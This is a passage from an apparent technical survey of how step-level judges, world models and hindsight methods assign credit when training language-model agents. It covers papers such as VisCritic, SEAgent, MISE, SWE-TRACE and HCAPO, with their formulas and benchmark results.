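Llama-4-Maverick used the copy in almost every task and lost eight points, while the smallest Qwen model used it in 7% of tasks. When Qian and colleagues required the models to simulate before acting, results fell further. Agents often planned again after each simulation without making progress. In the paper's procedure, each simulation also uses one of the agent's limited turns, which may account for some of the loss. The study had no separate judge to compare several futures, so it tests look-ahead less directly than the desktop experiment. But the simulated outcomes were accurate here too, and most agents still failed to benefit from them.

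### Predicted screens and real screens

In *VisCritic*, Jiachen Qian (2026) trained a scorer to compare screenshots taken before and after an action, given the action and the task. An image encoder divides both screenshots into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. The scorer subtracts one screenshot's numbers from the other's and gives the most weight to the patches that changed most. It then estimates the chance that the action succeeded, rates the progress made, and names the type of error, such as a click on the wrong button or an action with no effect.

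VisCritic can work before or after execution. Before execution, a separate world model has to predict the screen that each candidate action would produce, and the agent runs the action whose predicted screen scores highest. After execution, VisCritic compares the screen before the action with the real screen after it. If the estimated chance of success is below 0.5, the agent can retry or go back. Jiachen Qian makes checking after execution the default because it uses the actual result and doesn't depend on a learned predictor. The scorer also learned from real screenshots, so it may judge predicted screens less accurately because they are simplified layouts.

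With the agent ShowUI on AndroidWorld, the full system finished 24.8% of tasks. Without the check after execution it finished 21.4%, close to the 19.8% of the agent with no scorer. This is thin evidence that real screens are better than predicted ones. The test used 34 tasks, so the 3.4-point difference amounts to about one task per run, and removing the check also removes the agent's chance to repair its mistake. The check takes only 66 milliseconds, but because it runs after the action, it can't stop one that the agent cannot undo.

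### Predicted videos for robots

A real trial on a robot takes time and can damage things, so a predicted one is more attractive. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026), from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, presents a world model trained on about a million robot trajectories. The model takes one camera image and a planned sequence of arm and hand positions, and produces a video of the predicted result.

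A second model watches 16 frames of the video and gives three ratings between 0 and 1: its confidence q that the task succeeded, the progress p, and whether the video is visually valid, a. To choose an action, the system combines them:

score = a × [q + λ(1 − q)p]

The weight λ sets how much partial progress counts when success is doubtful. Because a multiplies everything else, a video with obvious faults scores low even if it appears to end in success. This guards against impossible predicted consequences, but not against plausible ones that are wrong.

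The evaluator correctly judged success in 92.6% of videos from a robot simulator and 91.4% of videos from the world model. Both figures measure whether it recognised what the video showed, so if the world model wrongly shows the robot picking up a cup, a verdict of success still counts as correct. A separate test ran the same planned movements in the simulator and the world model. After the world model had trained on 1,000 extra attempts at the test tasks, its predicted success rates for five versions of a robot policy correlated almost perfectly (0.994) with those in the simulator. Averages over 200 starting situations can agree this closely even if the model is often wrong about individual situations, and choosing an action depends on those individual predictions.

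Choosing actions with the predicted videos raised the success rate in the simulator by 47.7% relative to running a single sampled action, enough to lift a 40% success rate to about 59%. But the system both chose among several candidates and used their predicted outcomes, so some of the gain may come from having more candidates. Isolating what prediction adds would require the same evaluator to choose among the same candidates without the videos.

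### When is prediction worth it?

How accurate predictions need to be depends on how well the judge would do without them. Suppose a judge picks the better of two actions 95% of the time when the predictions are right and 30% of the time when they are wrong. If the predictions are right 90% of the time, the judge picks the better action 88.5% of the time. If they are right 73% of the time, as after three steps in the earlier example, it picks the better action about 77% of the time. Both results are large improvements for a judge that would be right 60% of the time without predictions. A judge that would already be right 85% of the time improves slightly with the more accurate predictions and does worse with the less accurate ones. Looking further ahead can also reveal consequences that a one-step prediction would miss, so the best number of steps has to be found by testing.

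The judge must also be able to use a correct prediction. If it picks the better action only 70% of the time even when given the real outcome, a perfect world model can't raise its accuracy above 70%. The desktop experiment suggests that prompted general models often have this limitation, and that training the judge to recognise a finished task may then help more than improving the predictor.

A world model is unnecessary where the environment can be saved and restored easily, as in a virtual machine, because running each candidate action gives the true outcome. Prediction is more useful when trials are slow. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* generates a full robot trajectory in 24 seconds, while a person operating a real robot needs 60 seconds, plus about 24 more to reset the scene. Li and colleagues describe a system for machine-learning research, where a single training run can take hours, that predicts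 which of two programs will perform better and runs only that one.

Prediction would be most useful for actions that nobody can reverse, such as a payment or a change to a company's records, but the effects of these actions can be especially hard to predict. Li and colleagues report that language models often fail to predict the indirect effects of an action in business systems, where much of the relevant state is hidden from the agent.

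## How are the steps of a finished trajectory labelled?

After an attempt ends, the record shows what followed each action, so a judge doesn't have to predict it. But the record doesn't show how much each step contributed to the result. To estimate this, a judge can read the record and rate the steps, or a program can calculate credit by comparing what an agent does in successful attempts with what it does in general.

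### Marking the first error

A judge of a failed attempt can simply say where it first went wrong, and a fixed rule can turn that answer into labels. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAgent*, trained agents this way to use desktop programs without human demonstrations. Their judge reads every screenshot of an attempt, writes a short caption for each, and reports whether the attempt succeeded, where any redundant steps begin, and which step was the first error. The labels follow from that report:

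- If the attempt succeeded without redundant steps, every action is positive.
- If it succeeded but became redundant at some step, only the actions before that step are positive.
- If it failed, the actions before the first error are positive and the error itself is negative.

If a failed attempt has eight steps and the first error is step 5, the rule labels steps 1 to 4 positive and step 5 negative, and leaves steps 6 to 8 unlabelled. An outcome reward would have given all eight steps the same low score, including the first four, which the agent should repeat.

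It also loses useful information. Suppose the agent puts the cold mug on the side table at step 5, picks it up again at step 6, sets off for the microwave at step 7 and runs out of actions at step 8. Steps 6 and 7 are the right way to correct the mistake, but the agent learns nothing from them because they have no label. And if the agent looked into the same empty cupboard twice before step 5, both looks are labelled positive, because the rule checks for redundant steps only in successful attempts.

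In training, each positive action becomes a reference. The agent proposes eight new actions for the same step, and GRPO rewards each one for being the same type of action as the reference and for being close to it, for example how near a click lands to the recorded click. This resembles the reference matching in PRO-CUA's baseline, except that failed attempts also supply references, up to the first error. For each negative action, a separate term in the training objective pushes the policy away from that action. The weight on this term has to stay small. On tasks in the code editor VS Code, the trained agent succeeded 34.8% of the time without the term, 37.7% with a weight of 0.2, and 23.1% with a weight of 0.8.

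Training a separate agent with step labels for each of five desktop programs raised the average success rate from 11.3% to 32.2%. Two older methods, DigiRL and WebRL, each reached 21.8%. They used the same judge, but only for a verdict on the whole attempt, and trained a second model to turn that verdict into a score for each step. These results suggest that step labels work better, although the methods also differ in how they update the policy.

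The quality of the judge mattered at least as much. With a 72-billion-parameter model that hadn't been trained for judging, GRPO lowered the VS Code agent's score from 13.0% to 11.6%. The judge that worked has only 7 billion parameters, but Sun and colleagues had trained it on 860 attempts annotated by GPT-4o. They kept an annotation only if its verdict on the attempt agreed with the benchmark's check. This filter removes wrong verdicts about success, but it can miss annotations that put the first error at the wrong step.

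### Separating what an action did from what it was for

A single positive or negative label combines whether the action did what the agent intended with whether that intention served the task. For example, the agent may succeed in placing the cold mug on the table even though doing so is wrong for the task. In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) have their judge assess the two separately.

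The judge is a prompted language model, Qwen3.6-27B, which works through the record in stages. It first divides the steps into consecutive groups that each pursue one subgoal, such as finding the mug or heating it. It bases the division on what the agent wrote at each step, since adding the screenshots made the final labels slightly worse. For each group it then writes down what the task requires at that point. Only after that does it rate the group's actions, with the later actions of the group in view. Every action gets one label for execution and one for contribution, and a fixed table turns the pair into a score:

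| Contribution to the subgoal | Completed | Partial | Failed | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Useful and efficient | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Useful but inefficient | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Exploratory | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Redundant | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Harmful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Placing the cold mug is labelled "completed" and "harmful", so it scores 0. Walking to the microwave is labelled "completed" and "useful and efficient", so it scores 0.8. The table penalizes bad luck and clumsiness heavily, since a click aimed at the right button also scores 0 if it misses.

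The judge then answers the same two questions about each group as a whole, and revises its answers once it has seen all the groups. An action's final reward is its own score multiplied by its group's score. For example, if the agent washes a mug that is already clean, turning on the tap may score 0.8 as a step in washing it, but the washing as a whole may score only 0.2 because it is redundant. The reward for turning on the tap is then 0.16.

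Grouping also limits how much a later success can raise an earlier mistake's rating. In one spreadsheet task, an agent tried to fill a column, clicked in the wrong place, opened an unrelated screen, closed it and then filled the column on a second try. An outcome reward would give the misclick some credit for the success. With grouping, the misclick belongs to the first try and counts as harmful, while pressing Escape to close the screen counts as useful.

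Shang and colleagues added these rewards, at half weight, to the usual outcome advantage and trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on tasks in Chrome and two LibreOffice programs. The average success rate over three runs was 22.6% before training, 30.4% with the outcome reward alone and 34.5% with the step rewards added. Step rewards from SeekJudge, another judge of computer-use steps, gave 31.4%. Most of the improvement came from the outcome reward, and the more elaborate step rewards added about four points.

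Judging slowed collection from 92.3 attempts an hour to 60.3 when the system waited for the judge after every attempt. Judging in the background brought the rate back up to 87.9, but required running the judge alongside the agent.

### Judging with the answer key

Shang and colleagues examined 63 steps on which their judge disagreed with human labels and traced 41% of the errors to gaps in the judge's knowledge of the program. For example, it mistook the password manager for the way to the cookie settings. A longer record doesn't necessarily help such a judge, because it may misread the later screenshots in the same way. An answer key supplies the missing knowledge.

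Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, gave such a key to Gemma 4 31B and had it review the attempts of four agents. The tasks were customer service for an airline and a shop, from the τ²-Bench benchmark, and purchases in WebShop. For the customer-service tasks, they gave the judge the reference actions, the grading criteria and the simulated customer's hidden instructions, but not the later conversation. The labels therefore come from finished attempts but don't use hindsight. For WebShop, they also told the judge to treat each action as if it had not yet run.

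A language model can be more tolerant of valid alternatives than simple matching, and in customer service it is prompted to pass any harmless variation and anything it is unsure about. For each mistake, it writes a one-sentence critique and the action the agent should have taken. In WebShop, the model may refer only to what the agent could have seen. It can point out that the agent searched without the requested colour, but it can't mention the target product, which the agent can't know when it works alone.

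These labels are used to train the agent by imitation, not as rewards. Each training example keeps the mistaken action in the conversation, adds a note that it was wrong, and has the agent produce the critique and then the corrected action. Actions the judge approved stay in the data at a tenth of the weight. On new tasks, the trained agent gets no notes or critiques.

Zeng and colleagues compared this with training on the corrected actions alone. Adding the critiques raised the success rate of all four agents in both environments, by 8.4 percentage points on average. Much of that average comes from the Nemotron 3 Nano 4B agent on WebShop, which scored 58.9% with critiques and 31.6% without. The other seven gains average about 5.6 points.

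The next table shows how much the key contributed on the customer-service tasks. The figures are success rates after training with critiques, using the detailed version of the judge's instructions.

| Agent | Before training | Judge without key | Judge with key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 34.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 44.7 | 52.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 57.7 | 60.3 |

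Removing the key lowered scores by 7.5 points on average. Keeping the key but replacing the detailed instructions with a minimal version lowered them by fewer than three. The judge's knowledge of the task therefore mattered more than how carefully the prompt described a mistake. The judge also didn't have to be stronger than the model being trained. When Gemma 4 31B reviewed its own attempts with the key and trained on the result, it improved from 65.1% to 69.4% on customer service and from 53.1% to 61.0% on WebShop.

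Training the three smaller agents to copy the stronger model's successful attempts lowered their WebShop results to between 15% and 19%, below their untrained results, because they learned to keep searching and never bought anything. Critiques of an agent's own attempts avoid this problem, but they require an answer key, which benchmarks include and most requests from real users don't.

### Tying the judge to the real result

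An agent can also judge itself, which requires neither a stronger model nor a key. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, tested this mainly in a text game where the agent explores a house and cooks a meal. The game awards points for few actions: chopping a tomato may earn some, but reading the cookbook and picking up the knife earn nothing, although the agent can't cook without them. To fill the gaps, the model reads the whole record after each attempt and rates each of its actions as 1 or −1.

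An untrained model approved 81% of "inventory" actions, which list what the agent is carrying. That was far too many, because checking may be sensible once, as it might be for the agent with the cold mug, but by the tenth time it achieves nothing. After the agent was trained on the model's ratings, "inventory" made up 24.28% of its actions.

The judge made this error even though it had the full record. A likely reason is that the command always works and does no visible damage, so nothing later in the record shows that running it was a mistake.

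Yao and colleagues correct it by comparing the model's opinion of an attempt with the score the attempt really earned. Their method, MISE, adds this reward to each attempt:

r = 2 × clip(1.2 − 2 × |p_real − p_self|, 0, 1) − 1

Here p_real is the share of the available points that the agent earned, and p_self is its average rating of its own actions. Both are meant to lie between 0 and 1, so ratings of −1 and 1 have to be rescaled first. The clip function sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

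If the agent earns 30% of the points but gives itself an average rating of 0.8, the gap is 0.5. The expression inside the clip is then 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, and the reward is 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6. A gap of 0.1 or less earns the full +1, and a gap of 0.6 or more earns −1. An agent that fills its attempts with inventory checks and approves of them all now loses reward, because its ratings rise without any increase in its score.

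This correction works on averages, so it can't identify which action the model overrated. The model could close the gap by disapproving of useful steps while still approving of inventory checks. Still, the results suggest that the correction helps. The table shows success rates on the cooking game's test tasks. PPO uses only the game's points, the next method adds the uncorrected ratings, and MISE adds the ratings and the correction.

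| Model | Untrained | PPO | Uncorrected self-judge | MISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 17.2 | 24.5 | 25.6 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 13.1 | 20.9 | 22.8 | 24.9 |
| Gemma2-9B | 17.3 | 29.8 | 30.5 | 32.9 |

Even the biased ratings improved PPO slightly, by 0.7 to 2.0 points. Correcting them added another 2.1 to 3.3, so the inventory habit had removed much of their potential benefit. PPO alone still ranks last, and PPO with corrected ratings first, when the average includes two other environments, ScienceWorld and WebShop.

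Another way to restrain a judge is to let it rank only attempts that had the same result. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, do this for agents that repair bugs in software, where a set of tests decides whether the repair works. For each bug, a language model writes a rubric that covers which files should matter, what kind of change to expect, whether the agent avoids pointless repetition, and how many steps it should need. A trained scorer then reads the finished attempt and gives it one score s between 0 and 1. The reward combines s with the test result:

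- if the tests fail, reward = (1 − γ) × s
- if the tests pass, reward = γ + (1 − γ) × s

The constant γ lies between 0.5 and 1. If it is 0.7, a failed attempt gets at most 0.3 and a successful one at least 0.7, so even an orderly-looking failure ranks below every success.

During training, the scorer that Han and colleagues call a process reward model gives each whole attempt one number for how the agent worked, rather than labelling its steps. A wasted step and a decisive one in the same attempt therefore receive the same credit. The benefit comes from comparing attempts. When every attempt in a group fails, an ordinary outcome reward gives the policy nothing to learn from, but the rubric can still give a higher score to the attempt in which the agent looked in the right file.

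In such a group, though, the judge has more influence than you would expect from the formula. Suppose four attempts fail with rubric scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. With γ at 0.7, their rewards are 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.18. GRPO as used here divides by the standard deviation, so the best attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73, the same as if it alone had passed the tests. A small difference in the judge's scores for failed attempts can therefore change the policy as much as a real success.

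Adding the rubric to training on test results raised the share of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified that were repaired. The share rose from 36.2% to 38.9% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 61.1% to 63.5% for one with 30 billion, or about a dozen more bugs for each model. Both agents also used about 10% less text per bug, as expected, since the rubric rewards economy.

Han and colleagues used the same scorer to choose actions before they run, giving it the record so far with one candidate action added. With this method, the larger agent repaired 71.2% of the bugs, taking an average of 36.5 minutes each. Running several complete attempts and selecting among them repaired 69.9% and took 63.8 minutes.

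### Calculating credit from results

All the labels so far depend on a judge's opinion of an action or an attempt, but credit can also come from how often an agent takes an action. If the agent takes it more often in successful attempts than overall, the action probably helps.

Take the example policy from the opening section again, at the side table with a cold mug. In 100 attempts from that moment, the expected numbers are:

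| Action | Attempts | Successes | Share of attempts | Share of successes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place the mug | 60 | 12 | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |
| Go to the microwave | 30 | 24 | 30% | 60% | 2 |
| Check its hand | 10 | 4 | 10% | 10% | 1 |

The last column divides the share of successes by the share of attempts, and is called the hindsight ratio. Bayes' rule shows what it measures. For an action a in a state s,

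P(a | s, success) = P(a | s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

Dividing both sides by P(a | s), the ordinary probability of the action, gives

P(a | s, success) / P(a | s) = P(success | s, a) / P(success | s) = Q(s, a) / V(s)

The ratio is therefore the factor by which the action changes the chance of success. An action that raises the chance from 0.4 to 0.6 has a ratio of 1.5, and one that lowers it from 0.4 to 0.2 has a ratio of 0.5. The advantage, Q − V, equals V × (ratio − 1). Going to the microwave has an advantage of 0.4 × (2 − 1) = +0.40, as in the opening section.

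A judge that looks ahead estimates how likely success is once the agent takes the action, while a method that looks back estimates how likely the action was, given that the agent succeeded. Both can aim at the same quantity, and with perfect information both give Q/V.

Forward estimates and hindsight frequencies need different evidence, however. Hindsight frequencies include consequences that a forward estimate may miss, but they give no information about an action the agent has never tried, and they are undefined where the agent never succeeds. They can also be computed from failures. Placing the mug accounts for 48 of the 60 failures above (80%) but only 60% of attempts, so the corresponding ratio for failure, (1 − Q)/(1 − V), is 1.33.

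The equation holds for one state and one policy, so the frequencies are hard to collect. Suppose all eight attempts in a training group reach the side table. Three then go to the microwave, and two of those succeed. Of the other five, one succeeds. Going to the microwave then accounts for two thirds of the successes and three eighths of the attempts, a ratio of 1.78. If one of the two successful trips had failed by bad luck, the ratio would have been 1.33. In a long task, the eight attempts may not share a state after the first few steps, and rerunning the agent many times from every step would take a lot of compute.

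### Estimating the ratio with a language model

Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced this kind of hindsight credit in 2019. They trained a separate model to estimate how likely each action was given what followed. HCAPO, the method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses the agent's own language model instead. For each step of a successful attempt, HCAPO adds the successful outcome to the prompt, and the model computes how probable the recorded action is given that outcome. This probability is averaged over the pieces of text that make up the action, so that a long command doesn't score low just because of its length.

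That gives the top of the ratio. The bottom should be the ordinary probability of the same action in the same state, but HCAPO uses the average hindsight score of all the steps in the attempt. Tan and colleagues justify this by noting that an action's ordinary probability is the average of its hindsight probabilities over all possible outcomes. But HCAPO averages over the steps of one successful attempt rather than over possible outcomes, which can rank the steps in the wrong order.

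Suppose an attempt has only two steps that matter. Going to the microwave has an ordinary probability of 0.3 and a hindsight probability of 0.6, so its true ratio is 2. Once there, the agent opens the door with a probability of 0.95 whether or not the attempt will succeed, so that step's true ratio is 1. Dividing each hindsight score by their average, 0.775, gives about 0.77 for going to the microwave and 1.23 for opening the door, so the routine step gets more credit than the decisive one. HCAPO reduces this error by setting negative hindsight credit to zero in successful attempts, so the decisive step keeps its credit from the outcome but gets no extra.

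The numerator of the ratio is also a language model's estimate, which is less objective than a frequency counted from real attempts. A count would show that repeated inventory checks are no more common in successful attempts than in others. A model that reads about a success may still raise the probability of such a check because it seems typical of a successful agent. HCAPO defines credit by a formula, but it still relies on the model's judgement of what success looks like, as do the judges that read the record.

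HCAPO provides little information about the steps of failed attempts, because it multiplies each ratio by the attempt's outcome reward. When that reward is 0, the product is 0 for good and bad steps alike. By contrast, the first-error rule in *SEAgent* takes its negative labels only from failed attempts.

HCAPO adds its hindsight term to the usual GRPO advantage, so the outcome still counts for every step. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the agent, this raised the success rate from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop and from 77.6% to 91.4% on the household tasks of ALFWorld. Spreading each step's credit over neighbouring steps raised the ALFWorld rate further, to 96.9%, which suggests that the scores may identify the right part of an attempt more reliably than the exact step. The gains are large for a method that needs no separate judge or human labels. They show that the scores are useful in training,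 but not that they are good estimates of Q/V.

The extra computation is another pass of the model over the recorded actions. Because the model only scores existing text, this should take less computation than having a judge write an explanation for every step, and the environment doesn't have to run again.

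## Does seeing what happened next make the labels better?

A judge that reads a finished record has more evidence than one that stops at the action, but it may not use the extra evidence well. Liu and colleagues tested this on six models by varying how much of the record they saw and what question they had to answer. They found that later evidence can help or hurt, depending on the question.

### Two views and two questions

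Three of the six are decision models, which return a score between 0 and 1, or a probability for each of several options, instead of text. They are JEV from TypeSafe AI; Decider v1.2, which Perplexity fine-tuned from the language model Qwen3.8-27B; and GPT Decisions, which OpenAI built on GPT-6 Luna. The other three, GPT-6 Luna and two versions of Qwen3.8-27B, are general language models that answer the same questions. One Qwen version writes its score as a number, and the other's score comes from the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No".

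The tasks come from ALFWorld, with at most 30 actions per attempt, and WebShop, with at most 15. In some ALFWorld tasks, the agent must heat, cool or clean an object before putting it somewhere. When JEV chose the actions itself, it finished 14.7% of these fixed-order tasks, compared with 70.8% of the tasks in which it had to place two objects in either order.

JEV fails on the ordered tasks in the way the cold mug example suggests. Liu and colleagues collected 116 situations in which one action would put the object in place too early. JEV gave that action 63.8% of its probability and gave only 14.6% to actions that led towards heating, cooling or cleaning the object. When the goal no longer mentioned placing the object, the share for these actions rose to 77.6%. JEV could therefore favour the actions needed to heat a mug, but it put more probability on the easier requirement when the goal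 also included placing the mug.

JEV was given two views of an attempt to see whether it makes the same mistake as a judge. The short view ends with the action, before the environment replies, and the long view runs to the end of the attempt. Both hide the official result, but the long view keeps ALFWorld's last observation because it describes the effect of the last action without reporting success.

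There were also two questions. The success question is how likely the agent is to finish within the remaining actions if it takes this action and then continues as before. This probability is Q(s, a) from the opening section. The contribution question is whether the action was useful progress toward the goal, whatever the final result.

The first comparison used attempts that eventually succeeded. In each, the judges answered the contribution question about the first action after one of the 116 situations. JEV's average score rose from 0.41 with the short view to 0.59 with the long view, and the other five models' scores rose too.

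Because all these attempts succeeded, the rise in scores has two possible explanations. Seeing the outcome may have helped the judges identify actions that turned out to be useful, such as a walk to the microwave. Or the judges may have scored every action higher because the attempt succeeded, which would raise the scores of useless actions just as much. Telling these apart requires comparing the scores of useful and useless actions from the same attempt.

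### Useful and useless steps in one attempt

For this, Liu and colleagues used the simulator's own records to sort actions into three groups. A milestone achieves a subgoal, such as heating the mug. A no-op leaves the environment unchanged and either repeats what the agent has already done and seen or draws a reply that the command had no effect. All remaining actions count as "other". They then had the judges score 462 ALFWorld attempts that each contained at least one milestone and one no-op. These are JEV's average scores with the long view:

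| Question | Milestone | Other | No-op |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the task succeed? | 0.632 | 0.604 | 0.577 |
| Did the action contribute? | 0.659 | 0.440 | 0.298 |

The success question barely separates milestones from no-ops. Q(s, a) averages over all the ways an attempt might continue, but a judge with the long view has seen one continuation and knows how it ended, so the sensible answer is nearly the same for every step. A second look at an empty shelf, for example, scores well if the agent finished the task anyway. The answer to the contribution question can differ from step to step, and all six models separated milestones from no-ops more widely when they answered it.

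General inflation therefore can't explain JEV's scores on the contribution question, since no-ops still score low even with the whole attempt in view. But this comparison varies the question and always uses the long view, so it doesn't show how well JEV would separate the same actions with the short view. The short view may be enough for many no-ops, because the past alone shows that the agent is repeating itself.

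The labels also contain many errors. A perfect judge would give the R milestones in an attempt the R highest scores. By this measure, even with the long view and the contribution question, Decider v1.2 missed 36.5% of milestones and GPT-6 Luna missed 54.1%. On the equivalent test for no-ops, which should get the lowest scores, the version of Qwen that answers "Yes" or "No" missed 51.3%, and the version that writes a number missed 80.8%.

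### How the scores change as the record grows

One ALFWorld attempt shows how later evidence changes the labels. The agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It first put the mug in without heating it, then took it out, heated it and put it back. The table gives JEV's answers to the contribution question for some of the steps.

| Step | Up to the action | With the next observation | With a quarter of the remaining record | Whole record |
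|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Look around again | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 6. Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 7. Take the mug out | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 8. Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 9. Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 10. Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 12. Put the hot mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

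With the short view, JEV makes the same mistake as a judge that it makes as an agent. It rates putting the mug in the cabinet early far above going to the microwave. Adding the next observation makes this worse, raising the early placement's score to 0.90, because it confirms that the mug is in the cabinet. That score falls only once the record includes later steps. The score for opening the microwave rises from 0.18 to 0.66 once the record includes the heating that followed.

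Seeing the whole record corrects only part of the error. JEV now rates heating the mug above the early placement, but it still gives the placement 0.60 and the walk to the microwave 0.50. An agent trained on these scores would get more credit for the mistake than for the walk that fixed it.

Across 2,849 actions in 167 attempts, adding the next observation moved an action by an average of 1.95 places in JEV's ranking of the actions in its attempt, and adding the whole record moved it by 3.30 places. These changes are sizeable, since an attempt had about 17 actions on average, but they don't measure accuracy. The cold mug example shows that an action can move in the wrong direction.

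### What an agent learns from the labels

The scores are meant for training, so the more practical test is which of them produces the best agent. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO and added JEV's score s for each action to the usual outcome advantage:

advantage = outcome advantage + 0.5 × (s − average score in the group)

The group consists of all the actions in eight attempts at the same task. If the average score is 0.5, an action that scores 0.76 gains 0.13 and one that scores 0.23 loses about 0.14. The outcome still carries more weight in most groups, but actions within one attempt now receive different credit. Scoring every action in a training run of 19,200 attempts cost $22 to $30.

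The table shows the trained agents' success rates. The middle columns split the 140 ALFWorld test tasks into 68 ordered tasks and 72 others by combining the published results for the six task types.

| Training signal | ALFWorld, all | Ordered tasks | Other tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 72.8 | – | – | 56.8 |
| Success question, short view | 79.0 | 75.0 | 82.9 | 67.7 |
| Contribution question, short view | 78.3 | 79.9 | 76.9 | 66.6 |
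| Success question, long view | 69.3 | 70.6 | 68.1 | 68.3 |
| Contribution question, long view | 82.9 | 86.8 | 79.2 | 71.4 |

The long view raised success by 4.6 percentage points on ALFWorld and 4.8 on WebShop when the judge answered the contribution question. When the judge answered the success question, the long view lowered ALFWorld success by 9.7 points and hardly changed WebShop success. Later evidence therefore improved the training signal only when the judge had to say what the action contributed.

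Most of the gain over outcome rewards came without later evidence. JEV's short-view scores raised ALFWorld success by about six points, compared with ten for the best method, and WebShop success by about ten points, compared with fifteen. The long view helped most on the ordered tasks, where an action's value depends on what comes after it. On the other tasks, the agent trained with the short view and the success question did best.

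The comparison with outcome rewards is less reliable than the comparisons among the four judges, because the outcome-reward figures come from an earlier paper by other researchers. On WebShop, even the long-view success question does 11.5 points better than outcome rewards, although its scores should mostly repeat the outcome. A difference in the training setup could account for some of that gap.

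The differences among the judges are also fairly small for the amount of testing. On ALFWorld, 4.6 points is six or seven tasks out of 140. Liu and colleagues tested each trained agent three times, which shows how much scores vary between test runs. Scores could vary more if the training were repeated too. Still, the long view helped with the contribution question in both environments, and on ALFWorld it helped where the earlier tests suggest it should.

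The choice of question had a clearer effect on how quickly the agents worked. In WebShop, the two agents trained with the contribution question finished 50.7% (long view) and 45.4% (short view) of tasks within five actions, compared with 27.7% and 33.7% for the two trained with the success question. A detour that doesn't endanger the task lowers the score on the contribution question but has little effect on the score for the success question.

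JEV finished only 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks when it acted as the agent, about half the rate of the best agent it helped to train. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to the judge seeing the consequences of an action, which an agent has to predict. That can be only part of the reason, since agents trained with JEV still reached 78% and 79% when it saw no consequences. Agents learn a good deal from outcome rewards alone, and the judge only has to add something useful to them.

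A larger agent with 7 billion parameters reached 83.8% on ALFWorld with the best combination, 6.2 points more than with outcome rewards alone. On WebShop it reached 73.6%, a gain of 7.5 points. These gains are smaller than those of the 1.5-billion-parameter agent. The larger agent has no short-view results, so it isn't clear whether later evidence still matters at that size. Both environments are also text games with short attempts, unlike a software project that takes hundreds of steps.

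We can learn less from the experiment about scoring actions before they run than the short view might suggest, because JEV scored only actions the agent had already run and none of the alternatives it had passed over. JEV's scores were also compared across different situations, which puts the success question at a disadvantage. Suppose an agent holding a cold mug has a 40% chance of success, and setting off for the microwave raises it to 80%. Another agent already holds a hot mug and has a 90% chance, and a pointless look around lowers it to 88%. A perfect judge of Q scores the pointless look higher than the useful trip, at 0.88 against 0.80. Credit assignment needs Q − V, the change in the chance of success, which is +0.40 for the trip and −0.02 for the look. When a judge scores several candidates at one moment, as in PRO-CUA, V is the same for all of them and doesn't affect the comparison.

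### The next screen answers a different question

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) seems to offer a simpler comparison. It uses two judges to remove bad steps from desktop agents' training data. The progress critic is given the task, the history, the current screen and the proposed action, and judges whether the action is possible and likely to bring the task closer to completion. The action critic is given only the action and the screens before and after it, and judges whether the action had its intended effect. On 200 sampled steps, the progress critic agreed with human experts 88.7% of the time and the action critic 90.6%.

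The difference amounts to about four steps in 200, which could easily be due to chance. Even a large difference wouldn't show that seeing the next screen makes a judge better, because the two critics judge different things. The action critic judges execution and the progress critic judges contribution, a distinction Shang and colleagues also build into their labels. If the agent opens the wrong file without trouble, the action critic should approve and the progress critic should object. If it aims at the right button and misses, the verdicts should be reversed.

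Experts also checked the two critics by different standards. Those checking the progress critic judged whether the action was a reasonable plan given the history and the current screen, and only those checking the action critic saw the next screen. If an action looked sensible but turned out to be a mistake, both the expert and the progress critic could approve it, and this would count as agreement. The 88.7% therefore measures how closely the critic agrees with a person who has the same limited view, and the critic may be right about the task less often than that.

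Seeing one more screen often isn't enough to reveal a mistake. Bu and colleagues had annotators go through 300 failed attempts and mark the first step where someone could recognise the original error. Many errors became visible only after several steps. In one attempt, the agent was supposed to save a system report to the desktop. It typed a command that wrote the file to the current folder, apparently assuming this was the desktop, but the report ended up in the user's home folder.

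### How accurate are step labels?

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the human-labelled test sets. It contains 1,000 attempts by five models at 200 tasks, which include web research, tool use and customer service. Annotators labelled each of the 8,509 steps +1 if it was correct and helpful, 0 if it was neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. After a mistake, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

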